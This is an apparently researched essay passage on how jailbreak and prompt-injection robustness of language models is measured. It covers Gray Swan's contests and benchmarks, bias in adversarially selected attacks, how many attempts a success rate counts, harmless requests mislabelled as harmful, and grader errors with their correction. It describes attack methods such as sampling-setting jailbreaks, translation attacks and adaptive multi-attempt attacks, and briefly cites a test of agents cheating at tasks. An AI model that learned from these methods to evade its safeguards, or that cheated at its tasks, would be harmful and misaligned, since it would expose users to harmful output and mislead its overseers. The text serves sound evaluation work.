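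The index applies this reasoning only in part, because it does not test what an attacker can do by altering the weights. An open model's score therefore makes it look safer than it is against a determined attacker. The score is also too harsh for a company that runs the model behind a good filter, since its customers will never use the model without the filter. Comparing open models with each other avoids the problem, and Artificial Analysis publishes a separate chart for that purpose. A company choosing between a closed service and an open model with its own filter would need to test the open model with the filter installed.

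### Gray Swan's tracker and competitions

Gray Swan gets the fixed tests in its Frontier Hazard Tracker from competitions. The company runs public red-teaming contests on its Arena website, where it has held 19 challenges, tested 147 models and paid more than $1 million in prizes since September 2024.

The first contest set the pattern. According to *Announcing the Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship*, participants chatted with 25 anonymous models in an order that differed from person to person, and could skip any model and return to it later. Hiding the names keeps contestants from picking targets by reputation. Varying the order keeps any one model from always facing people who are just warming up or tired. Gray Swan (2024) reported 631 participants and 100,000 attempts for that contest. The contest of November 2026 drew 5.7 million attempts, more than 1,200 per participant. An attempt here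 is a single message, so a contestant who spread an attack over ten messages made ten attempts.

The break rates that Gray Swan published for 24 models in that contest ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates depend partly on who attacked which model. Suppose experts break either of two equally robust models in 10% of attempts, and beginners in 1%. If the first model receives 2,000 attempts from experts and 8,000 from beginners, its break rate will be 2.8%. If the second receives 8,000 from experts and 2,000 from beginners, its rate will be 8.2%, and it will look about three times as weak because it attracted better attackers. Contestants who can skip models and earn money by breaking them are unlikely to spread themselves evenly. Still, the highest rate in November was 38 times the lowest. The mix of attackers in this example could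 produce at most a tenfold difference, so the models at the two ends of the real range very probably do differ in robustness.

The fixed benchmarks remove this source of error by testing every model with the same attacks. For chemical and biological misuse, Gray Swan reports the "chance of a break within one attempt", which is how often one attack from the collection succeeds on a single try. The collection includes both single messages and longer conversations. Gray Swan also found that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so an attacker who keeps trying would do better than this figure suggests.

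For prompt injection, the company also publishes the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that chance as 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, misreads the first figure as success in "94.3% of 15 attempts", which would be about 14 of the 15. If the attacks had equal and independent chances of success, each would need to succeed only about 17% of the time to produce the 94.3% figure.

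Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so outsiders can't inspect them and have to trust the company, even though some of the developers it grades are its customers. Kahn reports that it helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for a separate contest on prompt injection that ended in early November. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", the document a company publishes about a new model.

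Gray Swan says it pays for the public evaluations itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, and keeps editorial control of the results. Some of those results are awkward for its partners, which is decent evidence against crude favouritism. Nvidia is working with the company on 12 new benchmarks, and Nvidia's model came last in both the November contest and the prompt-injection test. According to Faisal, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst score, 62.8%, on a test of how often agents cheat at their tasks.

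A developer that hires Gray Swan before release learns how its attackers work and can train its model against similar attacks. If the public benchmark draws on the same community of attackers, that model may score better than an equally robust model from a developer that didn't hire Gray Swan. This could happen without anyone breaking the conflict-of-interest policy. A second evaluator with different attackers could check whether the ranking holds.

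### Attacks that survive because they worked

Keeping an attack because it fooled one particular model makes the test harder for that model than for the others. Evaluators naturally want to keep attacks that worked, since one that has never fooled any model seems to waste a place in the test. Researchers on language understanding ran into this unequal difficulty years before anyone built a jailbreak benchmark.

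In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested computer programs that answer questions about short passages. They added a distracting sentence to each passage without changing the right answer, and the average score of sixteen published systems fell from 75% to 36%. In a harsher version, they searched for strings of words, often ungrammatical, that would mislead one particular system. Those strings were very effective against that system but much less effective against others.

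In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams, Dinan and colleagues (2020) had people write the attacks. The task was to decide whether one statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Writers composed statements until the model got one wrong, and that statement went into the collection once other people had confirmed the writer's answer. The researchers ran three rounds, with stronger models in the later ones. The test sets contained only statements that had fooled the model, so the model targeted in the first round scored zero on that round's test. It was obviously better at the task than random guessing, which would have scored about 33%.

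Dynabench, which Kiela, Bartolo, Nie and colleagues described in a 2021 paper of the same name, turned this procedure into a permanent platform. People wrote new questions against current models, and the questions were supposed to get harder as the models improved. The researchers acknowledged that they could not account for future models, but they hoped that targeting several different current models would be a good enough approximation.

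Samuel Bowman and George Dahl (2021) objected to the approach in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* They argued that a model can top such a leaderboard by making different mistakes from the target model rather than fewer, and that this would give researchers an incentive to build models that were unusual but no better. Phang, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested this worry in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used 18 different models, one at a time, to filter the easy items out of existing tests. Stronger filtering models produced harder tests, as intended, but the ranking of the other models could change depending on which model did the filtering. The filter also kept a disproportionate number of items on which human annotators disagreed about the right answer.

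The same thing can happen with jailbreaks. Take 1,000 candidate attacks and three models, A, B and C, each of which falls for exactly 100 of them. Suppose A and B have 20 of those attacks in common, and C falls for 10% of whatever attacks A and B fall for. The three are equally robust against the full collection, but the measured rates depend on which attacks the evaluator keeps:

| Attacks kept in the test | A | B | C |
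|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The 100 that fooled A | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| The 180 that fooled A or B | 56% | 56% | 10% |

Keeping only the attacks that succeed against A makes A look extremely weak. It also ranks C above B, even though neither was used to choose the attacks, because B's weaknesses resemble A's. Pooling the attacks that succeed against A or B makes those two look equal again, as they should, but it doesn't correct the comparison with C, which still looks more than five times as robust as either.

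### Whether competition attacks have the same fault

Attacks collected in a contest can, in principle, bias a test against the models they were developed on. A contestant sees a model's replies and adjusts the attack until it works, so each successful attack is fitted to that model, even if the model's name is hidden. Including many models in the contest greatly reduces the bias. If 24 models each supplied an equal share of the attacks, only about 4% of the test items would come from any one model, and the attacks developed on it could have little effect on its score.

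The models will contribute unequal shares of the attacks unless the evaluator makes the shares equal. At the rates seen in November, 10,000 attempts on the weakest model would yield 1,140 breaks, and 10,000 on the strongest would yield 30. An evaluator who drew attacks at random from all the successes would get mostly attacks that beat weak models. Many of those would fail against every strong model, so the strong models' scores would bunch together near zero. Choosing only attacks that beat the strongest model would spread the scores out again, but it would be unfair to that model for the same reason the first Adversarial NLI test was unfair to its target. Taking the same number of successful attacks against each model is a sensible compromise.

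Pooling attacks still favors newer models. Attacks collected in the summer can't include any developed against a model released in late November, but they may include many that fooled an older model on the same chart. This could account for part of the apparent progress from one generation to the next. Scoring each model only on attacks developed against other models would partly correct the problem. In the invented example, A would face only the attacks that fooled B, and its rate would fall from 56% to 20%. C would still look better at 10%, because A and B share weaknesses that C lacks, but the difference would be much less exaggerated. An evaluator can do this without revealing any private items if it has recorded which model each attack was developed against. Regularly adding attacks on the newest models, as Gray Swan's contests allow, also helps.

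Contests can also select for grader mistakes. Contestants win money when the grader declares a break, whether or not the reply would help anyone do harm. If a grader wrongly counted 1% of the failed attempts in the November contest as breaks, that would produce about 55,000 false breaks, more than a third of the 157,308 reported. An evaluator who built a benchmark from the reported breaks would then include many prompts that had only fooled the grader, much as Phang and colleagues' filter kept the disputed items. Having people check each attack before adding it to the benchmark would remove many of these.

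Scale AI has tried to prevent the selection problem at the start. For one of its adversarial datasets, red teamers wrote 91.5% of the prompts from scratch without targeting any particular model. A member of the safety team who had written none of the prompts and seen no model's replies then removed duplicates and prompts of clearly low quality. This is about as fair as a fixed test can be, but it probably also produces weaker attacks, since the writers had no replies to learn from. For Fortress, Scale AI compromised by having writers develop the prompts against a balanced mix of leading models.

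Bowman and Dahl's objection has less force for jailbreaks than for reading tests, because real attackers choose jailbreaks to exploit a particular model's weaknesses. An attack that works on only one model still endangers the people who rely on that model, and its developer should want to know about it. But the result is misleading when an evaluator uses it to rank that model against others that nobody attacked as hard. To rank models fairly, an evaluator can either choose attacks without regard to how any of the ranked models respond, or give skilled attackers the same time and budget for each model.

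## What an attack success rate counts

Once evaluators have chosen their attacks, they still have to decide how to count the results. Suppose they try three attacks on each of ten harmful requests, once each. The first attack works on requests 1 to 4, the second on requests 4 to 6, and the third on requests 7 and 8. The same thirty replies give three different success rates:

| What the evaluators count | Result |
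|---|---|
| Successful tries, out of all tries | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Requests achieved by the best single attack | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Requests achieved by at least one attack | 8 of 10 (80%) |

Each rate describes a different attacker. Someone who picks an attack at random and tries it once will succeed 30% of the time. Someone who knows the best attack and uses only that one will succeed on 40% of the requests, and someone who tries every attack will succeed on 80%. Researchers have called all three figures the attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the term ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. Even the narrower label "Top-1" means the rate from trying every attack in one large comparison of jailbreaks, and the rate for the single best attack in another well-known paper.

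Rates also differ in whether the attacker tuned the attack on the test requests. An attack tuned on those ten requests may do much worse on ten new ones, so its rate on the original ten can overstate how well it would work on other requests.

### Estimates and the quantities behind them

Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a clinical trial. In their example, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% of those on the standard treatment. These percentages describe the patients in the trial. A doctor who concludes that the new treatment is better is using them to estimate survival rates among future patients. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand. The doctor is also assuming that three-year survival is the right thing to compare, which it might not be if the new treatment had terrible side effects.

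Suppose the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. The comparison would be unfair because patients on the new treatment had a year less in which to die. Adding patients would not fix this. It would narrow the confidence interval, which measures the uncertainty from studying a limited number of people, but the two survival rates would still cover different periods.

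An attack success rate is an estimate in the same sense. Evaluators test a few hundred requests because they want to know about all the harmful requests of some kind that people might make. In Chouldechova and colleagues' scheme, the threat model fixes the estimand by specifying which replies count as harmful, which requests are in scope and how common each is, and what the attacker can do. The evaluators also need a rule for combining several attempts at the same request. If one success is enough, the estimand is:

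α = the probability that a request, drawn at random from those in scope, gets a harmful reply on at least one of the permitted attempts

The published rate estimates α from one list of requests, one set of attacks and one grader. Two such rates support a conclusion about which model is safer if they meet two conditions, conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence requires that it make sense to compare the two estimands, as it would not for two-year and three-year survival. Measurement validity requires each rate to be a good estimate of its estimand.

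A definition of failure can be precise without being useful. Evaluators could define a failure as any reply that contains the word "hibiscus" and count failures without error, but they would learn nothing about safety.

Using the same test on both models does not guarantee a fair comparison either, so evaluators have to check that it measures the same thing in each. Training a new model on the benchmark's prompts, for example, changes what those prompts measure. Sometimes a fair comparison requires different tests. A company checking a Canadian chatbot for toxic speech needs prompts in English and French, and the two sets can measure the same thing if they share a definition of toxic speech.

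The scheme also casts doubt on the common practice of comparing hazard categories within one model. Suppose attacks succeed on 40% of requests about adult content and 10% of requests about hate. The model may be weaker on adult content, or the adult-content requests may be milder. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. The comparison would make sense if the evaluators drew both sets of requests from real conversations, because the rates would then measure how often each kind of request succeeds in ordinary use.

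### Repeated attempts

The number of attempts changes the estimand more than almost any other choice. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so:

chance of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With a 1% chance per attempt, this comes to 9.6% for ten attempts, 39.5% for 50 and 98% for 392.

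The number 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues introduced a jailbreak that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. They reported a success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, compared with 0.31 for an established method that uses a computer search to find text to add to the request.

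The two methods had very different numbers of chances to succeed. For their own method, Huang and colleagues collected 392 replies per request, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring program chose the most promising reply, which a grader then judged. The rival method ran its search for 500 steps and then took a single reply. So the 0.89 is roughly the chance that at least one of 392 replies is harmful, while the 0.31 is the chance that a single reply is. If each reply to a request had a 1% chance of being harmful, the request would almost always count as a success for their method and almost never for the rival method.

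The two numbers are not enough to tell which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would let the rival method use 392 of the 500 pieces of text it had generated along the way and count a success if any of them worked.

They also tested whether the settings themselves mattered by taking 49 replies under every setting for each of the same 100 requests. On the 13B model, the chance that a single reply was harmful stayed at about 20% under nearly all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures (higher temperatures make word choice more random). But the chance of at least one harmful reply in 49 rose as the replies became more random.

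The success rate over 49 attempts can rise while the rate for one attempt stays the same. Suppose, as an extreme example, that with little randomness a model always answers 20 of the 100 requests and never answers the other 80. The success rate is then 20% for either one attempt or 49. If more randomness gives every request a 20% chance of getting an answer on each attempt, the rate for one attempt is still 20%, but 49 attempts will succeed on practically every request. The actual shift was milder. Many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, which is enough for an attacker who keeps trying. On the smaller 7B version of the model, the single-reply rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings themselves had some effect there.

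If a jailbreak gets fifty attempts, the obvious comparison is fifty attempts at the plain request. In a large study, Junjie Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreaks on eight models, making about 50 attempts per request with each jailbreak but sending each plain request only once. Llama 2 7B Chat was among the safest models in the study, and 31% of the plain requests succeeded on it. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent it the same 160 requests 50 times each at a very high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once.

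The best jailbreak in the original study reached 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%. The figures are not strictly comparable because the two teams used different graders. Fifty replies also give a grader fifty chances to mistake a garbled reply for a harmful one. Even so, a 60% rate is weak evidence that a jailbreak helps if repeating the plain question does as well or better. These Llama models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, but the same arithmetic applies to any model whose replies vary.

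### The attempt curve of Claude Opus 4.5

Some developers now publish success rates for different numbers of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its model Claude Opus 4.5 includes a Gray Swan benchmark of attacks on AI agents. The attacks came from a public contest, and Gray Swan picked ones that had worked on several models, so they are stronger than a typical attempt. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after 10 and 63.0% after 100. The same test could therefore be cited to show that the model stops 95% of these attacks or that it fails 63% of the time, depending on how many attempts are counted.

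If every goal had the same 4.7% chance on every attempt, the formula would predict 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The real figures are lower after ten attempts and far lower after a hundred. The most likely reason is that some goals are much harder to achieve than others. Attackers achieve the easy ones in the first few attempts and are left with the hard ones, so each further attempt adds less. Using very similar attempts would have a similar effect, because if one fails, the others probably will too.

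Two invented mixtures of easy and hard goals fit the published figures well:

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | – |
| Every goal has a 4.7% chance per attempt | 4.7% | 38.2% | 99.2% | 100% |
| 63% of goals have a 7.5% chance, the rest none | 4.7% | 34.0% | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| 60% of goals have a 7.8% chance, the rest 0.08% | 4.7% | 33.7% | 63.1% | 82.0% |

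The last two rows are almost identical up to a hundred attempts and then diverge. In one, the model is safe on 37% of the goals. In the other, it is safe on none, and an attacker with a thousand attempts achieves 82% of the goals. Nobody can tell from the three published figures which row is closer to the truth, so the curve is a poor guide to what happens beyond the largest number of attempts tested.

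The number of attempts allowed also affects how far apart two models appear. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 and an earlier model, Sonnet 4.5, in coding tasks against Shade, a Gray Swan program that adapts its attacks. Without extended thinking (a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering), a single attempt succeeded 0.7% of the time against Opus and 29.9% against Sonnet, a 43-fold difference. With 200 attempts, the rates were 17.5% and 87.5%, a fivefold difference.

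In a similar test where the models operated a computer, the number of attempts allowed changed whether Sonnet's additional safeguards seemed to help. With extended thinking on, the safeguards cut the success rate of a single attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%, but the rate after 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. The safeguards probably didn't make the model weaker. Every 200-attempt figure in that test is a multiple of 1/14, which suggests that there were only 14 goals and that the rise came from one of them. Testing a few goals many times can give a precise estimate for those goals but reveals little about others.

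When Anthropic tested a browser agent, it divided the number of successful attacks by the number the agent encountered, because models take different routes through a website and some never reach the page with the hidden instructions. If an evaluator plants 100 attacks, an agent encounters 40 of them, and ten succeed, the rate is 25% of those encountered and 10% of those planted. The 25% figure is better for judging how well the model resists an attack it has read. The 10% figure is closer to the user's risk on those websites, though an agent could also score low on it by navigating too poorly to reach the page.

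### Figures for later models

Anthropic has replaced Opus 4.5 several times, and the nearest figure for a recent model is for Opus 5, from July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers in a Gray Swan test of prompt injection succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes it as the company's most robust model yet on Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark. Mythos 5.2 followed in November.

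The 2.0% isn't directly comparable with the 33.6% that Opus 4.5 scored after only ten attempts, because the figures come from different benchmarks with different numbers of attempts. The improvement may well be real and large, however. The formula can roughly adjust for the number of attempts. If each goal has its own fixed chance of being achieved on each attempt, a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts can grow to at most about 13% after 100, because any spread in difficulty would slow the growth. That is far below 63%. But the formula can't correct for a change in the attacks, and an attacker who learns from each failure could exceed 13%.

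Results for Opus 4.8 show how much the choice of attack can matter. In Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate was 5.5% after 15 attempts, but VentureBeat reports that the adaptive program Shade succeeded 7.03% of the time with a single attempt in a coding environment, without additional safeguards. Extra attempts can't make an attacker less successful, so the two figures must measure different things. The benchmark used a fixed collection of attacks, while Shade had adapted to its targets, and the tasks also differed.

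When Opus 4.5 operated a computer with extended thinking on, Shade never succeeded in 200 attempts, even without the extra safeguards. For its successor, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat gives success rates of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th in the corresponding kind of environment. At least part of the increase may come from a harder test rather than a less secure model, because Anthropic had responded to the earlier zero by announcing that it would develop stronger adaptive attacks. In a constrained coding environment, Opus 4.6 stopped all 200 attempts.

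### Base requests that are not harmful

A test with a sensible attempt budget and a clear estimand can still give bad results if its base requests are wrong. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten in each of 16 categories, to violate the usage policies of companies such as Google, OpenAI and Meta. When the requests were sent once without any jailbreak, the share counted as successful ranged from 31% on Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% on Vicuna 7B, another open model. In some categories, including adult content, the rate reached 80% to 94%.

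Either the models were remarkably unsafe or many of the requests were not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found many harmless ones. Two of those about adult content were for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how subscriptions to adult websites work. On any reasonable reading, the companies' policies don't forbid a model from answering either one.

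They then went through the ten requests about political activities, using the version of OpenAI's policy probably in force at the time. It prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. Only one request would clearly break the policy if the model complied. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Many of the ten were questions about whether the model *could* do something, and didn't name a candidate, a cause or an audience. In response to a request for help producing social media posts for a campaign, Llama 3 asked for more details and wrote no posts. It refused the request that clearly broke the policy, which was about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages.

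Chu and colleagues reported success rates of over 80% for jailbreaks in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading, and their reading of the requests supports this. They published a detailed review of only this category, so it is unknown how much of the overall 31% to 52% comes from harmless requests.

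Harmless requests in a test raise some models' failure rates more than others'. Suppose 40 of 100 requests labeled harmful are actually harmless. A sensible model answers those 40 and refuses the other 60, so the test records a 40% failure rate. A model that refuses everything scores 0% and looks much safer, although it differs only in refusing the harmless requests too. If a jailbreak then gets the sensible model to answer 20 of the 60 harmful requests, the recorded rate will be 60%, while the true rate is 20 out of 60, or 33%.

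This also affects the 83% that Chouldechova and colleagues got by repeating plain requests. They used the same 160 requests, so the figure doesn't mean that Llama 2 would eventually help with 83% of truly harmful requests. Their argument about the baseline still holds, because the same harmless requests also raised the jailbreaks' success rates in the original study.

A high success rate on plain requests is a reason to read the requests before drawing conclusions about the model. For example, the low score for sexual content in MLCommons' draft benchmark may mean that the models handle the subject badly, or that the requests include more cases on which reasonable people disagree.

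Deleting every request that a model answers without a jailbreak would remove the harmless requests, but also the model's most serious failures, the harmful requests it answers for anyone who asks. It would also tie the list to the model used as the filter, bringing back the unfairness of choosing attacks by whether they fooled one particular model. Having people judge each request against a written policy, before they see any replies, avoids both problems. This is slow, and the seven borderline cases out of ten suggest that the judges will often disagree.

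### Red teaming without a rate

Chouldechova and colleagues limit their criticism to red teaming that produces numbers for comparison. Red teaming done only to show that a failure is possible, or to discover new kinds of failure, doesn't require a rate. If one transcript shows a bank's chatbot revealing another customer's balance, the bank knows the failure is possible and can start looking for the cause without knowing how often it happens.

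The question of what counts as a failure still arises, since a transcript proves nothing if the balance in it was made up.

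## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

A bank can check its own records to see whether the balance in a transcript is real. For most harmful requests, there is no such record to check, so the verdict depends on what the grader looks for. This may be the absence of a refusal, relevance to what the attacker asked, harmful content, or content that is correct enough to use.

When the detective-novel assistant is asked who killed the colonel, its possible replies show how these can differ. The right answer is again the doctor, and pointing to a culprit stands in for harmful content.

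| Reply | No refusal | Relevant | Points to a culprit | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Detective novels became popular in the nineteenth century." | Yes | No | No | No |
| "The colonel died in the library, shortly after dinner." | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "The gardener killed him." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "I can't say, but watch the man with the stethoscope." | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The doctor killed him." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

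A grader that checks only for refusals would count four of these five replies as successful attacks, including the one about the history of the genre, and would miss the hint that identifies the doctor. If it checked for the right answer instead, it would count two.

The simplest graders search the reply for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and count any reply without one as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared this method with a language model that followed a written rubric. For attacks that translate the request into a less widely used language, the phrase search gave a success rate of 96.0% and the rubric gave 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of these replies from one model and found that in 31 the model neither refused nor helped, but merely translated the request back into English.

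The StrongREJECT rubric scores a refusal as 0. It rates how specific and how convincing any other reply is, each from 1 to 5, then rescales the total to between 0 and 1. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes, although a specific and convincing answer can still be wrong.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures correctness by instructing a model to refuse questions with known answers, such as school maths problems, and then jailbreaking it. The "tax" is the share of its normal accuracy that the model loses when jailbroken. If a model usually solves 90% of the problems but only 60% after a jailbreak, the tax is one third. According to *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), the tax in those tests ranged from almost nothing to over 90%, depending on the attack, but it shrinks substantially as models become more capable. Treating a complete-looking answer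 as correct therefore leads to less error with the strongest current models than it did with older ones.

### Refusal or harm as the criterion

Most researchers don't say which of these they mean by success. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, while 23 adopted one from earlier work, 23 gave none, and 18 left the definition to the model that did the grading. Some papers did more than one of these.

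Wan and colleagues distinguish compliance, meaning the model did what the request asked, from harmful consequence, meaning its output could hurt someone. One model, asked for fake news, wrote an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, which more or less complied but would mislead nobody. Another agreed to explain how to make a bomb but gave a recipe for a sauce instead.

When Wan and colleagues labeled replies themselves, their criterion for success depended on how serious the request was. A reply to a request about weapons or hacking counted as a success if it gave steps, even if the steps would not work. A reply to a request about fake news or insults had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes did not count.

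This is a reasonable compromise, because the two criteria measure different things. If a model tries to explain how to build a weapon but gets the chemistry wrong, its safeguards have still failed, and its successor may get the chemistry right. But someone estimating how much damage people could do with the model today would be right to count the same reply as a failed attack.

### Changing only the grader

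In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested Garak, a widely used open-source program that attacks a model automatically and reports how often the attacks succeed. They ran 25 categories of attack on three models and collected about 23,000 replies. They graded the same replies both with Garak's default graders, most of which search for set words or patterns, and with a language model. The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories. In six categories they disagreed on more than half of the replies, and in one of those on 97%.

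Graders can disagree about individual replies without changing the success rate. Two graders who disagree on 40% of replies will still report the same rate if each calls half of the disputed replies successes. Erez and colleagues report that scores can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction, a figure they calculated from the share of replies on which the language-model grader disagreed with a second language model used as a checker. It is therefore the most that switching between the two models could change the rate, not an ordinary margin of error.

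The checker agreed with the language-model grader on 89% of replies in the 22 unstable categories, and with Garak's default graders on 72%. One researcher labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with the checker on 93%. The language-model grader was probably better overall, but the default graders did better in four of the 22 categories.

Wan and colleagues measured how much the success rate depends on the grader. They sent 520 harmful requests to two older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and applied eight graders to the replies. For one attack, which adds machine-generated text to the request, the graders' success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One of the researchers read all 1,040 replies to this attack and counted successes on 4.2% of requests for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, which is no real difference.

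Two of the graders would have led to opposite conclusions about which model was safer. The HarmBench classifier gave Llama 2 an attack success rate of 4.4% and Llama 3 a rate of 1.9%, although this gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI's moderation tool gave them rates of 3.5% and 7.7%. It wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's replies, 32 of which were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool evaluates only the reply, so it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb as dangerous.

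Graders can also miss nearly every success without anyone noticing. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models sort the same 900 replies into refusals, evasions, compliant answers and gibberish. The share they labelled compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900 replies, one small model found no compliant answers, while the reference grader found 128. The two still agreed on 78% of the replies, because most were plain refusals that any grader would recognise. The small model had labelled most of the 128 as evasive, apparently because many of the attacks disguised harmful answers as stories or history. Simply counting how often a grader uses each label would reveal this problem.

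### How grader errors change the success rate

A grader can miss real successes and it can flag failures as successes. Let α be the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of real successes that the grader catches, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Real successes make up α of the results and failures make up 1 − α, so on average:

observed rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

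Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems that both have a true rate of 0.5. On system A, the grader has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16. On system B, they are 0.90 and 0.30. Out of 1,000 requests to each system, 500 succeed and 500 fail:

| | Successes caught | Failures wrongly flagged | Observed rate | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 380 of 500 | 80 of 500 | 46% | 800 of 1,000 |
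| System B | 450 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 60% | 800 of 1,000 |

System B looks much less safe, even though the two systems are equally safe and the grader is 80% accurate on both. It is therefore not enough to check that a grader is equally accurate on every model.

In practice, a grader's error rate can differ between models. Wan and colleagues' counts imply that the HarmBench classifier caught 17 of 22 successful attacks on Llama 2 but only 10 of 26 on Llama 3. Most of the attacks it missed on Llama 3 produced fake news, fake reviews and other misinformation. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an older model, Claude 2.1, whose unusual way of responding safely graders often mistook for harm.

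False alarms matter most when the true success rate is low. If no attack succeeds, the observed rate equals the false positive rate. With a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, cutting the true success rate from 2% to 1% would lower the observed rate only from 6.7% to 5.9%.

Repeated attempts make grading errors more likely to produce a false success. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, independently each time, 100 failed attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an attack that makes many slightly different attempts had the highest success rate of those compared, but the lowest after a correction for false successes.

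### Correcting for grader errors

Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system A, this is (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16), or 0.30 / 0.60, which is 0.5. For system B, it is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), which is also 0.5. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the method to a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. Evaluators don't know a grader's TPR and FPR in advance, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them by comparing the grader's verdicts with human labels on a sample of replies.

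The correction is unreliable when TPR and FPR are close together, because it divides by their difference, and dividing by a small number magnifies any error. An error of three percentage points in the observed rate becomes five points in the corrected rate if TPR and FPR differ by 0.6, and 30 points if they differ by 0.1.

The correction is also unreliable when the error rates come from very few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applies the same correction to a different task, checking whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. One catalogue had only three labelled examples of non-existent items, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

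Correcting a model's results with grader error rates measured on another model can be worse than making no correction. Suppose an evaluator averages the grader's error rates on systems A and B, giving a true positive rate of 0.83 and a false positive rate of 0.23, and applies these averages to both systems. The corrected rates are 38% and 62%, so the correction widens a false gap of 14 points to 23.

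*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which one grader reversed the ranking of two models on biology questions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but the grader's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that assumed the same error rates for both models put it 33.0 points behind. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but left an uncertainty range of more than 100 points.

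Fiedler got better results by estimating each model's attack success rate from human labels and using the grader only to adjust that estimate. Suppose people find successes in 15% of a random sample of 200 replies, while the grader finds them in 25% of the same sample and in 22% of all 5,000 replies. The grader's results suggest that successes were slightly more common in the sample than in the whole set, so the estimate drops by up to three points, to as low as 12%. The less reliable the grader, the smaller the adjustment, so a useless grader has little effect on the estimate. The method still greatly overestimated the 4.8-point difference on the biology questions, putting it at about 14 points.

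### Rubrics, panels and human labels

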